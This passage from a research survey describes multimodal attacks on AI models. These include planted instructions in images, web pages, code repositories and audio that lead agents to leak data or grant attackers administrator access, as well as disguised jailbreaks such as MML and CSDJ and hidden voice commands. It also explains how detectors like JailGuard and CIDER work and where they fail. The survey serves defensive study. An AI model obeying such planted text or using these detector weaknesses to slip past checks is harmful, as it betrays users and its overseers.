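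The study used only eighteen images and tested models from 2024. Every image showed a lesion, so the study could test whether planted text makes a model miss disease, but not whether it makes a model report disease that isn't there. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, did test this. It used 100 clips of surgical and endoscopic video and eight tasks, such as spotting a polyp or a forgotten gauze sponge. False text that stayed on screen for the whole clip reduced accuracy from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL, an open model. Text that appeared only briefly did less harm. On ten clips without bleeding, an overlay that falsely reported bleeding reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%.

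That overlay stated a false finding rather than giving an order, much as the word "dog" does on the cat, so a detector that looks for commands might well miss it. When the researchers disguised the false text as the device information that surgical screens normally show, OpenAI's o4-mini-high detected visible bleeding in 50% of cases, down from 80% and no higher than with the obvious overlay. The same disguise made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro (93%, down from 100%). The test used only ten clips, so the uncertainty is large.

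The researchers also had the models describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict. These descriptions were also wrong under attack, so the researchers conclude that the text disrupts perception rather than only overriding the final answer. This explanation is less certain than the accuracy figures, because a model that already treats the false text as true may write a description to match it.

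### Planted text on an agent's screen

An agent can act on an instruction planted in an image, whereas a model that only describes the image can at most mislead its reader. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) rebuilt parts of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client, and prepared 306 test pages with planted instructions to misuse files, leak private data or send messages. They put the instructions in pop-ups on the first three sites and in ordinary chat messages and emails on the other two. People would usually notice the instructions, but the study assumes that the user has handed over the task and is not watching.

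Some of the agents ran in Anthropic's computer-use framework, which lets a model control a whole computer from screenshots and includes the company's defences against injection. Others ran in Browser Use, an open-source framework that limits the agent to web tasks and also lets it read the page's code. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had completed the attacker's task, and they agreed with human labels in 95% of the cases checked.

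| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |

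*Share of planted tasks that the agent completed, for five of the eight agents tested by Cao and colleagues.*

Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's defences with the lower figures for computer use. Their results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they ran in both frameworks, support this on the three sites with pop-ups. But on email the two figures are almost the same, and on Messenger the agent with the defences did far worse. The malicious tasks also differed between the frameworks. Many in one framework needed access to the whole computer, while none in the other did, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the defences. Adding a warning to the agents' standing instructions raised attack success for some combinations of model and site and lowered it for others.

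Whether the planted text suited the task seems to have mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when asked to reply to emails, but in 17% when asked only to summarise them. Someone answering messages expects requests, so a request to send a file fits in. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the planted text as an attack about two-thirds of the time on Booking.com and BBC News, where a pop-up with an odd demand stands out, but on email both Claude models did so less than 16% of the time.

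Newer agents may resist such crude attempts much better. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's own attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, but a developer's test of its own product is not comparable with VPI-Bench. Smaller and older models are still easy to attack. *MIRAGE* (2026) planted text where ordinary users can post and tested five agents that operate phone apps, built on GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.5V and three sizes of Qwen3-VL. All five were vulnerable, but the study has no comparison with harmless screens, so some failures may have been ordinary mistakes.

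### Coding agents and the InkJect claims

Programmers now let agents read whole code repositories, including any images in them. In July 2026 DeepKeep, a company that sells AI security products, announced what it called a new class of vulnerability, "InkJect". According to IT-Online, DeepKeep planted near-invisible instructions in an image in a public repository, which a model then fetched while carrying out a programmer's request. In one test the programmer asked for a simple information page, and the model also built a login system that gave the attacker administrator access. DeepKeep says that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 are susceptible, and that scanners missed some of the planted text that the models could read.

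The announcement says that success rates varied between models but doesn't give them, and nobody seems to have published an independent test. Clusmann and colleagues had already used faint text in images, so the new finding, if the claims hold up, would be that fairly recent models still act on such text during real programming work.

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) offers some independent support for that narrower point. It describes Ghostcommit, an attack demonstrated by the ASSET Research Group, an academic team. The team placed instructions in an image file and had a repository's standing guidance for AI agents refer to that file. A coding agent then followed the instructions during a later task. A human reviewer would see an ordinary-looking change with a picture attached, and might not open the picture. This makes DeepKeep's account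 more believable, but it doesn't show how often InkJect works or on which models.

### Requests that the user disguises

Safety training is commonly strongest for plain text, so the jailbreaks below put the harmful meaning elsewhere and rely on the model to reconstruct it.

FigStep puts the request in an image and pairs it with a neutral typed question, so the typed text alone contains nothing to refuse. HADES also moves the harmful words into the image, and adds a picture of the harmful subject to push the model further toward a harmful response. Its full version also includes computed pixel changes, so it overlaps with the attacks in the previous section.

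MML (Multi-Modal Linkage) also encodes the request so that the image doesn't show it plainly. The typed text contains decoding instructions but not the request itself. Filters that check the image and text separately therefore miss the complete request, but the model can decode it.

JOOD mixes a picture related to the harmful request with an unrelated one. The result looks unlike the examples the model was trained to refuse, but the model can still work out what it shows. CSDJ breaks the request into parts and surrounds them with many unrelated pictures. According to the CSDJ paper, these pictures distract the model by giving it so much to process that it is less likely to treat the whole as one forbidden request.

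All of these attacks require a model that can undo the disguise. Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) saw this in *PHANTOM* when they translated the typed part of their attacks. In Farsi, the success rate on DeepSeek-VL2 fell from 60% to 10%, apparently because the model no longer understood the task. On Gemma-4-26B, which handles other languages better, it rose from 46% to 53%. A disguise can therefore fail on a weak model for reasons unrelated to safety, and start working once the model improves.

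### How current models fare in PHANTOM

PHANTOM is a collection of 47,524 ready-made attacks, each combining an image with text. Gallivanone and colleagues started from 7,826 harmful goals in 55 subcategories and took most of the goals from four earlier benchmarks. They used six open models to produce attacks with five methods. For the evaluation, they planned a fixed set of 1,100 attacks per method, 20 from each subcategory, and ran them on nine open and six closed models. They used an automatic classifier to judge the answers.

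The other three methods, besides MML and CSDJ, are FC-Attack, which presents the request as a flowchart; BAP, which adapts the picture and the wording together; and IDEATOR, which has a VLM devise the attack over several turns of conversation. The researchers also tried FigStep, JOOD and HADES, but only in a preliminary trial with 50 samples per attack on a single open model. They then kept methods that worked well for the computation they required, so the five are strong attacks rather than a representative sample.

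| Model | BAP | IDEATOR | FC-Attack | MML | CSDJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B (open) | 22% | 27% | 19% | 96% | 51% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 40% | 19% | 77% | 86% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 30% | 61% | 76% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 38% | 71% | 85% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 9% | 71% | 56% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 33% | 63% | 3% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 26% | 67% | 15% | 78% |
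| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 66% |

*ASR for two of the nine open models and all six closed ones, from Gallivanone and colleagues.*

MML succeeded between 74% and 99% of the time on the nine open models and worked on most of the closed ones, except Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. MML almost never worked on Opus 4.7, but CSDJ succeeded against it three times in four and FC-Attack almost two times in three, so testing with MML alone would have understated the model's vulnerability to disguised requests.

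How well a model resists one attack is a poor guide to how well it resists another. Of the eight models in the table, Gemma-4-26B had the lowest attack success rate with FC-Attack and the highest with MML. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, MML's success rate fell from 56% to 3%, while BAP's rose from 8% to 44%. Across the six closed models, success rates with MML and BAP are almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of about −0.1), though six models are too few to conclude much.

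It is unclear why Opus 4.7 stops MML but not CSDJ. Anthropic may have trained the model on attacks like MML, or a filter in front of the model may recognise them. Gallivanone and colleagues count an empty answer as a failed attack, and report that the Claude models returned empty answers much more often than the GPT and Gemini models, most likely because of content filtering. MML's 43% success rate against Gemini also seems to reflect a defence that reacts to topics. That average includes four categories in which fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded, including privacy and physical harm, and two in which more than 90% succeeded.

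Some results in the MML column do not fit the planned sample. One category has four subcategories, so it should contain 80 attacks, and every result in it should be a multiple of 1.25%. This is true for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but not for GPT-5.4 (71.76%), Opus 4.6 (71.95%) or Gemini (3.53%), so these three models probably received different sets of MML attacks. The contrast between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still holds, but the size of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is less certain. The figures showing the worsening on BAP do fit the planned sample.

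The absolute numbers should be read more cautiously than the comparisons. Gallivanone and colleagues say that complete, direct compliance has become rare, and that harmful material more often appears within a long answer full of harmless context. Models that answer at length therefore score worse. About a fifth of the goals belong to a category that includes medical, legal and financial advice, where it isn't obvious that a model should refuse. The main results also give no success rate for the same requests typed plainly, so it's unclear how much the disguise contributed to each figure.

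### Why the pixels can look normal

A tampering detector that might catch computed noise would find few signs of tampering here. When a browser displays a planted pop-up, it draws the letters with the same fonts and sharp edges as the rest of the page. A planted email looks like any other email. The surgical overlay copied text that real devices put on the screen. A detector that flagged crisp lettering would flag nearly every screenshot, slide and scanned invoice.

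MIRAGE concludes that a filter for visual quality cannot reliably separate planted content from harmless screens. In its tests, how realistic the planted screens looked did not predict how often they worked, and a clumsy fake could still steer the agent.

Some variants leave detectable traces. The faint letters in the study by Clusmann and colleagues differed from their background by 17 steps out of 255, about the size of a common noise budget, and anyone who brightened the image would see them. JOOD's mixed pictures resemble double exposures, and CSDJ's are crowded collages. But people also send models collages, memes and badly exposed photographs for legitimate reasons. An attacker doesn't need to hide the text if the target works unsupervised, as VPI-Bench shows with plainly visible text.

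In the hardest case, the image contains nothing suspicious even to a careful reader. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built 360 test pages around common website notices, such as those asking users to sign in again, prove they are human or allow notifications. The harm comes from where the button leads, which only the page's code shows, so a detector could read every word in the screenshot correctly and still find nothing wrong.

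## Attacks through sound, video and physical objects

A still digital image reaches the model much as the attacker left it, apart from resizing and compression. Attackers have less control over how other inputs reach the model. A microphone often picks up several sounds at once, a model processes only some of a video's frames, and a camera views an object from a distance and angle that the attacker can't choose. These conditions defeat some attacks and make others possible. Research on video is even scarcer than research on sound. Only four of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated specifically target video.

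### Changing how a request is spoken

An audio-language model takes in sound, often together with text, and answers in text or speech. A user attempting a jailbreak can vary the wording of a spoken request, as with a typed one, and also its voice, accent, speed and mood.

Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared the options on ten open models. They turned 100 harmful requests into synthetic speech, gave the models only the audio, and had a language model judge the answers.

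| How the request reached the model | ASR |
|---|---|
| Read aloud plainly | 7.1% |
| Reworded as a jailbreak and read aloud | 17.6% |
| Placed inside a story or role-play | 37.6% |
| Buried among harmless material | 16.5% |
| Best of 20 voices (language, accent, emotion, age, gender, speed) | 45.8% |
| Best of 20 waveform edits (pitch, tempo, noise, echo and others) | 22.3% |

*Average over ten models without a defence, from Feng and colleagues.*

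The last two rows count an attack as successful if any of 20 versions works, so they aren't directly comparable with the single attempts above them. Some of the 45.8% may come from repetition alone, since the comparison doesn't include the same plain recording submitted 20 times. But the waveform edits also had 20 tries and succeeded only half as often, so the voice itself seems to matter. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) likewise reports that changing the vocal delivery made existing jailbreaks more successful. Searching through voices takes about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 for the story, so the story is the more practical attack.

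In most of these cases, a transcript would contain the harmful request. Changing only the accent or mood leaves the words the same, although changing the language also changes the text. A filter that checks an accurate transcript should therefore be hard to fool with an accent. A guard that processes the audio itself lacks this protection. The one Feng and colleagues tested stopped nearly all the plainly spoken jailbreaks but did little to stop the attack that searches through voices.

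### Computed noise that sounds like an echo

Attackers can also compute changes to a waveform with the gradient method used on pixels. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a third party who alters a recording, such as a song or a meeting, that someone else will give to a model, without knowing what the user will ask.

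Noise added to a recording tends to be audible as electronic hiss, so Chen and colleagues passed short stretches of the recording through computed filters that resemble the echo of a room. They optimised each 15-second recording over 100 user instructions and tested it on 100 others. The attacks' aims varied between making the model refuse to work and making it send the user's calendar to a stranger. Average success rates across 13 open models ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the aim.

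SpeechGPT was an exception, at 15% to 42%. It converts sound into tokens from a vocabulary of only 1,000, while two similar but vulnerable models have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues think the small vocabulary leaves the attacker too few options, which fits the earlier contrast between images and text.

An attack can work by altering only a small part of a long recording. On the smallest model, altering 15 seconds worked 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds raised the success rate in the ten-minute clip to 89%.

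These attacks need the model's weights, which *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) considers unrealistic because companies usually offer audio models only through an API, an interface for sending queries. That objection is weaker when a company publishes a close relative of the model it sells. Chen and colleagues took recordings that had already worked on open models and sent them to agents hosted by Microsoft and Mistral AI. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use in 58% of trials on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 65% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini. The rate was 41% on Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder as the open model used to make the recordings but a different language model. Attempts to make Voxtral Small give a particular web link succeeded only 14% of the time. As with image attacks, forcing exact wording transfers less well to other models than causing a general change in behaviour.

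The researchers kept only recordings that had succeeded locally, so these percentages overstate how often a new recording would succeed. They also supplied the tool definitions themselves and sent audio files rather than playing the sound to a device.

A transcript would probably not reveal this attack. The optimisation targets the model's answer and adds no spoken command to the recording, so a separate speech recogniser should return only the original words, or no words for instrumental music. Chen and colleagues' evidence that people would not notice the change is weaker than it looks, because they measured distortion against a copy with ordinary echo already added, which left the echo itself out of the measurement.

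### Commands behind the user's voice

Someone near the user can also play a command while the user is speaking. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) overlaid commands on ordinary instructions in ten ways, including ultrasound, distorted speech that resembles background noise, and speech in a foreign language. It tested 11 models in a sandbox, a closed test environment where tool calls have no outside effect.

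On average, the models followed the attacker in 49% of trials, ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite may have followed fewer attacks only because it understood less. When nobody was attacking, it carried out just 42% of the users' instructions, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Success varied even more by method than by model, averaging 82% for ultrasound and 6% for whispered commands.

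The attack often stops the model from carrying out the user's own instructions correctly, which the user could notice. Across all the models, the share of these instructions carried out correctly fell from 76% to 25%.

Commands played aloud in a room also weaken with distance. In physical tests, the inaudible commands weakened more than audible ones that listeners might not understand. *Sirens' Whisper* similarly notes that older ultrasonic methods depend heavily on the device and surroundings. Liu and colleagues tried selected attacks on a commercial phone with a built-in agent, the Doubao AI Smartphone, and report that they worked.

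A transcript can reveal these commands, but an ordinary one may omit the quieter voice. Liu and colleagues therefore built a detector that separates the two voices, checks whether they belong to different people, and then transcribes the second. The speaker check is needed because even a perfect transcript of both voices doesn't show which words came from the user. The method works less well where other people are talking, and in recorded meeting noise it flagged 35% of harmless instructions.

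### Video and the frames a model skips

Sampling can leave long gaps between the frames that a model receives. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, give the example of a two-minute video at 30 frames per second, which has 3,600 frames. A model that takes 16 of them at even intervals leaves gaps of about eight seconds. A four-second violent clip can fit inside one gap, where the model receives none of it but a person watching the video would see it.

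If the sampled frames are g seconds apart and a shorter clip of c seconds starts at a random point, the chance that the model gets no frame of it is

P(missed) = 1 − c/g

A four-second segment covers half of an eight-second gap between sampled frames. The attacker needs no pixel noise or access to the model. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (2026) calls such attacks "observation-level" because they exploit the choice of frames.

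Cao and colleagues added harmful material to 200 ordinary videos in three ways and counted how often five open video models failed to mention it.

| What the researchers added | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| A four-second clip | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| A small picture in the corner of every frame | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| A half-transparent layer over every frame | 93% | 82% | 93% |

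*Share of harmful clips that the models left out of their answers, averaged over five models, from Cao and colleagues.*

Sampling explains only part of this. In the last two rows, every frame the model received contained the material, yet the models' answers still rarely mentioned it. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the compression of each frame into few tokens and the weak influence of visual information on the written answer. In support, they found that one model's vision encoder, when used alone to classify the same videos, identified harmful ones considerably more often than the full model did. A detector attached to the encoder might therefore catch material that the model's answer omits, but only if that material appears in a sampled frame.

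How much frame sampling weakens a detector depends on the attacker's goal. Every skipped frame helps an attacker who wants to get a violent clip past a moderation system, and a detector given the same frames as the model misses the same ones. An attacker who plants an instruction needs it to be in the frames the model receives. A detector given exactly those frames will at least receive the instruction, but one that takes its own sample may not.

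Computed noise also has to allow for how models sample frames. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) spreads its changes across all frames, since changes to a few may miss the ones that another model selects. Choosing frames by their relevance to the user's question closes some gaps but lets attackers manipulate the selection. In *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025), one attack shifted the embeddings of harmful frames, which removed a third of those frames from the selection. The same kind of noise had no effect when the system sampled frames evenly without scoring them.

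### Patches and projected light

An attacker who can change only an object in front of a camera cannot directly set the pixels the model receives. At twice the distance, the object covers about a quarter as many pixels, so a fine pattern blurs into its average colour. A different angle moves the pattern to other pixels, and a passing cloud can change pixel values by more than 16 steps, a typical limit for adversarial noise. Physical attacks therefore usually need large shapes and strong colours, which people can see.

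NVIDIA's traffic light demonstration shows how far a successful digital attack can be from a successful physical one. NVIDIA had the weights of PaliGemma 2, knew the exact question, and changed the whole photograph in 20 steps. After four steps, "stop" still scored higher than "go". By the end, "go" was about 3,400 times as likely as "stop", according to the model's scores.

NVIDIA then tried an adversarial patch, with unlimited changes confined to a white square that stood in for a sticker. The patch worked in the digital image, but it depended so heavily on exact placement, lighting and camera noise that NVIDIA considers it unlikely to work in print. Attackers can make patches sturdier by optimising for many views at once:

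minimise E[L(t(x′))]

Here L is the loss as before, t is a random change to the position, angle or brightness of the patched picture x′, and E is the average over those changes. A pattern that works in only one exact position scores badly on this average.

An attacker can project light onto an object without touching it. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) tested a single coloured triangle of light. Nine numbers describe the triangle's position, size, shape and colour. In each of up to 200 rounds, a search program tried 50 triangles, then kept and recombined those that most reduced the model's confidence in the right answer.

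In digital simulation on 300 photographs, the triangles cut the accuracy of four versions of CLIP from 93–98% to 11–36%. They also affected full VLMs, with LLaVA-1.5's score for correct answers to questions about the pictures falling from 68% to 24%. The study's size limit means a triangle covers at most about 5% of a square picture, but at half opacity it can shift a pixel value by up to about 127 steps. The triangle is easy to see, but a viewer might mistake it for a reflection.

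For the physical test, the researchers shone a flashlight through coloured plastic and a paper cut-out onto household objects, and filmed them for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. The light fooled some models in many frames. OpenAI's original CLIP was the most vulnerable of the four models in simulation but among the more resistant in the physical test, so the digital results did not predict the physical ones. The tripod kept distance and angle fixed. For full VLMs, the paper gives only selected physical examples and no success rate.

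A detector that looks for tampering after capture has nothing to find in such footage, because the camera recorded the scene accurately.

### Agents that act on what they see

An embodied agent controls a machine such as a car or a robot arm. Scrambling the agent's whole view may achieve little, because its reasoning fails and it reports an error instead of moving. *ADVEDM* (2025) changes how the agent perceives one object and preserves the rest, so that the agent makes a sensible plan based on a false view of the scene. The attack is grey-box and is computed using only the vision and text encoders.

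In a general test on picture descriptions, an older method changed the target object's description in 85% of cases but preserved only 11% of the other content. ADVEDM's method for removing an object succeeded less often, in 77% of cases, but preserved 67% of the other content, which makes it more dangerous for a machine that moves. The attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in driving tasks and 64% of the time in robot manipulation. Those figures come from digital changes to image files, so a real attacker would also need access to the camera feed.

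A detector that checks for garbled output would miss such an attack, because the plan is valid. To catch the attack, the detector would need a second source of information about the scene, such as another sensor.

### What researchers have shown on deployed systems

Among these studies, only the sound attacks reached commercial systems, and only the Doubao phone test used a commercial device in a real room. The flashlight test was physical, but it targeted open research models.

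| Attack | Closest test to real use | Still untested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Altered voice | Audio files given to ten open models | Commercial assistants, sound through a microphone |
| Computed echo | Files sent to hosted Microsoft and Mistral agents | Phones and smart speakers |
| Command behind the user's voice | Selected attacks on one commercial phone | Success rates across a range of devices |
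| Harmful material in video | Five open models | A platform's actual moderation system |
| Adversarial patch | A digital image and one open model | A printed patch |
| Projected light | Flashlight, phone camera and open models | Moving cameras, commercial systems |
| Altered view for an embodied agent | Driving and robot tasks with altered images | Commercial cars and robots |

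## How the main detectors work

Researchers have built detectors around the different traces that the attacks described so far leave. Blurring a picture, for example, can stop computed noise from working. A disguised request keeps its harmful meaning, and a jailbreak may leave signs inside the model before it begins to answer. Consistency checks alter or rebuild part of the input and compare the results. Other detectors read the target model's internal signals, measure how far an input lies from known examples, or have a second model classify the input.

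### Consistency checks

Attackers usually find a working attack through a long search or build it from a careful template, so a small change to the input can break it. A similar change to a harmless question should barely affect the answer. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to detect both jailbreaks and injected instructions.

JailGuard makes several altered copies of each input, up to eight in the researchers' tests. It can alter images in ten ways, including flips, rotation, cropping, masking, blurring and colour shifts. The default setting combines three kinds of change, which the researchers chose from results on a development set. The target model answers every copy. JailGuard then turns each answer into a vector and calculates the cosine similarity between every pair.

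Each answer now has a row of similarities to all the answers, itself included. JailGuard divides the row by its total so that it adds up to 1, like a set of probabilities. It then compares the rows Qᵢ and Qⱼ of two answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Qᵢ ‖ Qⱼ) = Σₓ Qᵢ(x) · log( Qᵢ(x) / Qⱼ(x) )

The divergence is zero when the rows are identical and grows as they differ more. JailGuard flags the input if the divergence for any pair of answers reaches a threshold, which is 0.025 for images on MiniGPT-4.

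In an invented example, a model answers three copies of one input. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.9, the divergence between any two rows is about 0.004 and the input passes. If the third answer is instead a refusal with a similarity of only 0.3 to the other two, the divergence between the first and third rows is about 0.51, far above the threshold.

Identical refusals would produce almost no divergence, so JailGuard also flags any input for which every answer contains a standard refusal phrase. It can still miss an attack that works on every copy. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that JailGuard therefore depends heavily on the target model's own safety training. The altered pictures in the VISTA study also kept nearly all their effect after resizing, so a resized copy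 would often produce the same wrong answer as the original.

Some changes can also alter the correct answer to a harmless question. If a user asks what is on the left of a picture, flipping it horizontally changes the answer. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports that rotation caused false alarms for this reason.

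JailGuard only needs to send inputs to the target model and read its answers, but it needs many answers. Xu and colleagues timed it on five models and found that it took eight to nine times as long as answering normally. On LLaVA-1.5, one answer took 6.4 seconds without a defence and 53.2 seconds with JailGuard. An operator could shorten the wait by running the copies in parallel, but this would not reduce the total computation.

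*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the target model's description of an image matches the image. The target model first describes the image, and a text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, generates a new image from that description. One or more image encoders then turn both images into embeddings, and MirrorCheck flags the input if the cosine similarity between the embeddings falls below a threshold.

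MirrorCheck gives the model's description of an image to an image generator, then compares the generated picture with the original in embedding space. If pixel noise makes the model describe a pizza as elephants, the generator will draw elephants, and the new picture will be far from the original as long as the encoder used for the comparison still represents the original as a pizza. An attack computed on that encoder could fool the comparison too, so MirrorCheck can average the similarity over several encoders. A later version picks the generator and encoders at random and adds slight noise to the encoders' weights, to make it harder to design an attack that evades the detector.

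Fares and colleagues chose to compare two pictures, rather than the description and the original picture, because models that match text with images often handle word order and spatial relations poorly and may treat a sentence as little more than a bag of words.

MirrorCheck requires no training, but it needs example attacks to set its threshold. The researchers choose the threshold that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and they recommend recalibrating it for each combination of generator and encoder. The method also relies on the attack making the model misdescribe the image. A picture of a written request would probably pass if the model transcribed it accurately, because the description would be correct. A short answer such as "yes" would give the generator almost nothing to draw, so a question-answering system might have to request a separate description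 of the image.

The whole process took about 15 seconds per image on one workstation graphics card: 0.2 seconds for the description, 5 for the new picture and 10 for the comparison. Fares and colleagues say that generating the picture in 10 steps instead of 50 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds, with a small loss of accuracy. But that change alone would not shorten the 10-second comparison, so the 1.2-second figure either excludes the comparison or depends on some other speedup.

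Xu and colleagues' detector, CIDER, compares the image with the user's text to detect images optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests. They hypothesise that optimisation gives such an image some of the request's meaning, which moves its embedding closer to the request's. Denoising the image should move its embedding away again, while denoising a clean photograph should change its embedding little.

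A denoiser, a neural network that removes noise from pictures in small steps, processes the image 350 times. After every 50 steps, CIDER calculates

drop = cos(E_text, E_original) − cos(E_text, E_denoised)

where E_text is the embedding of the user's text and the other two are embeddings of the picture before and after denoising. If the drop exceeds the threshold at any check, the system refuses the request. The researchers use the drop because the similarity itself varies too much between requests for a single cut-off to work. Their evidence for the hypothesis came from five attack images made by Qi and colleagues and five ordinary photographs, each paired with 40 harmful requests.

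The threshold was set so that 95% of clean photographs passed, but those photographs were paired with unrelated harmful requests. An ordinary user's question is usually about the picture, so its similarity to the picture could fall when the denoiser removes real detail. The 5% false alarm rate therefore may not hold in ordinary use.

CIDER added about one second per input in Xu and colleagues' tests, however long the answer. It uses LLaVA's encoders even when it protects another model, so it also works with closed models. When it detects an attack, it refuses instead of answering from the denoised picture. Xu and colleagues found that many denoised attack images still jailbroke the model. They say that CIDER is meant only for computed images and that its value against other jailbreaks is uncertain. If an image computed to resemble a different photograph came with an innocent question, CIDER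 would have no harmful text to compare it with.

### Reading the model's internal signals

A model computes its answer in many stages, and a jailbreak that changes the answer may leave earlier stages partly unchanged. Detectors that read those stages need the model's weights, or at least its internal values. In practice, only companies running their own closed models and people running open ones can use these detectors.

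*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to calculate how the model's weights would have to change to make a particular answer more likely, but never applies the change. An attacker instead uses gradients to learn how to change the pixels.

The gradients are computed with "Sure" as the answer to every request. For a model with safety training, agreeing to a harmful request would mean undoing some of that training. Xie and colleagues therefore expect harmful requests, even on quite different subjects, to produce similar gradients in the weights responsible for refusals, and harmless requests to produce gradients that differ from these.

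To find those weights, the researchers used two harmful and two harmless prompts. They split the gradients of Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, into about 2.5 million rows and columns. They averaged the harmful prompts' gradients to get a reference, then compared each prompt's gradients with it. They kept a row or column if its average cosine similarity to the reference was more than 1 higher for the harmful prompts than for the harmless ones, out of a possible difference of 2. By their percentages, about 200,000 passed.

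For a new prompt, GradSafe calculates the gradient for the answer "Sure", compares the selected rows and columns with the reference, and averages the cosine similarities. It classifies the prompt as unsafe if the average is above 0.25. A second version feeds the individual similarities into a simple classifier trained on labelled prompts, which lets an operator adapt the detector to a particular kind of traffic.

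The researchers tested the assumption by replacing the safety-trained version of Llama-2 with the version before safety training. On a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.94 to 0.57. Random scores would give about 0.44. The method therefore seems to depend on how safety training changed the weights, so it would work poorly on a model whose safety training was poor.

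Xie and colleagues designed GradSafe for text, and later researchers applied it to VLMs for comparison. An image computed to make "Sure" more likely might interfere with the measurement, since GradSafe calculates its gradient for the same word. Calculating the gradient also requires a backward pass through the model, which producing an answer does not. According to the RCS paper, this takes too much computation for systems with heavy traffic.

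Each layer of a language model produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token, and the model converts the last layer's vector into scores for the next word. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same conversion to earlier layers to check whether refusal words such as "sorry" or "cannot" already score highly there. This doesn't require a backward pass.

They first collect the words that a model commonly uses to refuse harmful combinations of image and text. They then look at the five highest-scoring words in each layer and add any further refusal words, repeating this until they find few new ones. The result is a refusal vector r, with a 1 for every refusal word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. For each layer l, the score is

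F_l = cos(h_l, r)

where h_l contains the word scores calculated from that layer's hidden state at the last position of the prompt. A high value means that the layer already favours refusal words, even if the final answer would comply.

Jiang and colleagues use a few labelled prompts to choose the layers, subtracting the average score of the safe prompts from that of the unsafe ones in each layer. The chosen range runs from the first to the last layer where this difference is larger than in the final layer. HiddenDetect then calculates the area under the curve of F_l over that range and flags a prompt if the area exceeds a threshold. If the scores in three neighbouring layers were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the area would be 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45.

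HiddenDetect uses values that the model already calculates, so it adds little computation. But in the paper's own measurements, the refusal signal was weaker and peaked in later layers for jailbreaks, especially those with generated images. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later. The most successful attacks may therefore give HiddenDetect the weakest signal.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, replace the fixed list of refusal words with trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads one layer's hidden state. In their system, Learning to Detect (LoD), each probe calculates

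C_l = sigmoid(w_l · e_l + b_l)

where e_l is the layer's hidden state and w_l and b_l are learned values. The sigmoid turns the result into an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the input is unsafe. The researchers trained the probes on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, none of which used a jailbreak method, and discarded the probes that were not accurate enough. The remaining outputs form a short list of probabilities, one per layer.

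An autoencoder then examines the list as a whole. This is a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. Liang and colleagues trained theirs on 320 safe inputs only, so it learned to reconstruct the patterns that safe inputs produce. LoD flags an input when the reconstruction error

δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²

exceeds a threshold. Here S is the list of probabilities and Ŝ is the reconstruction.

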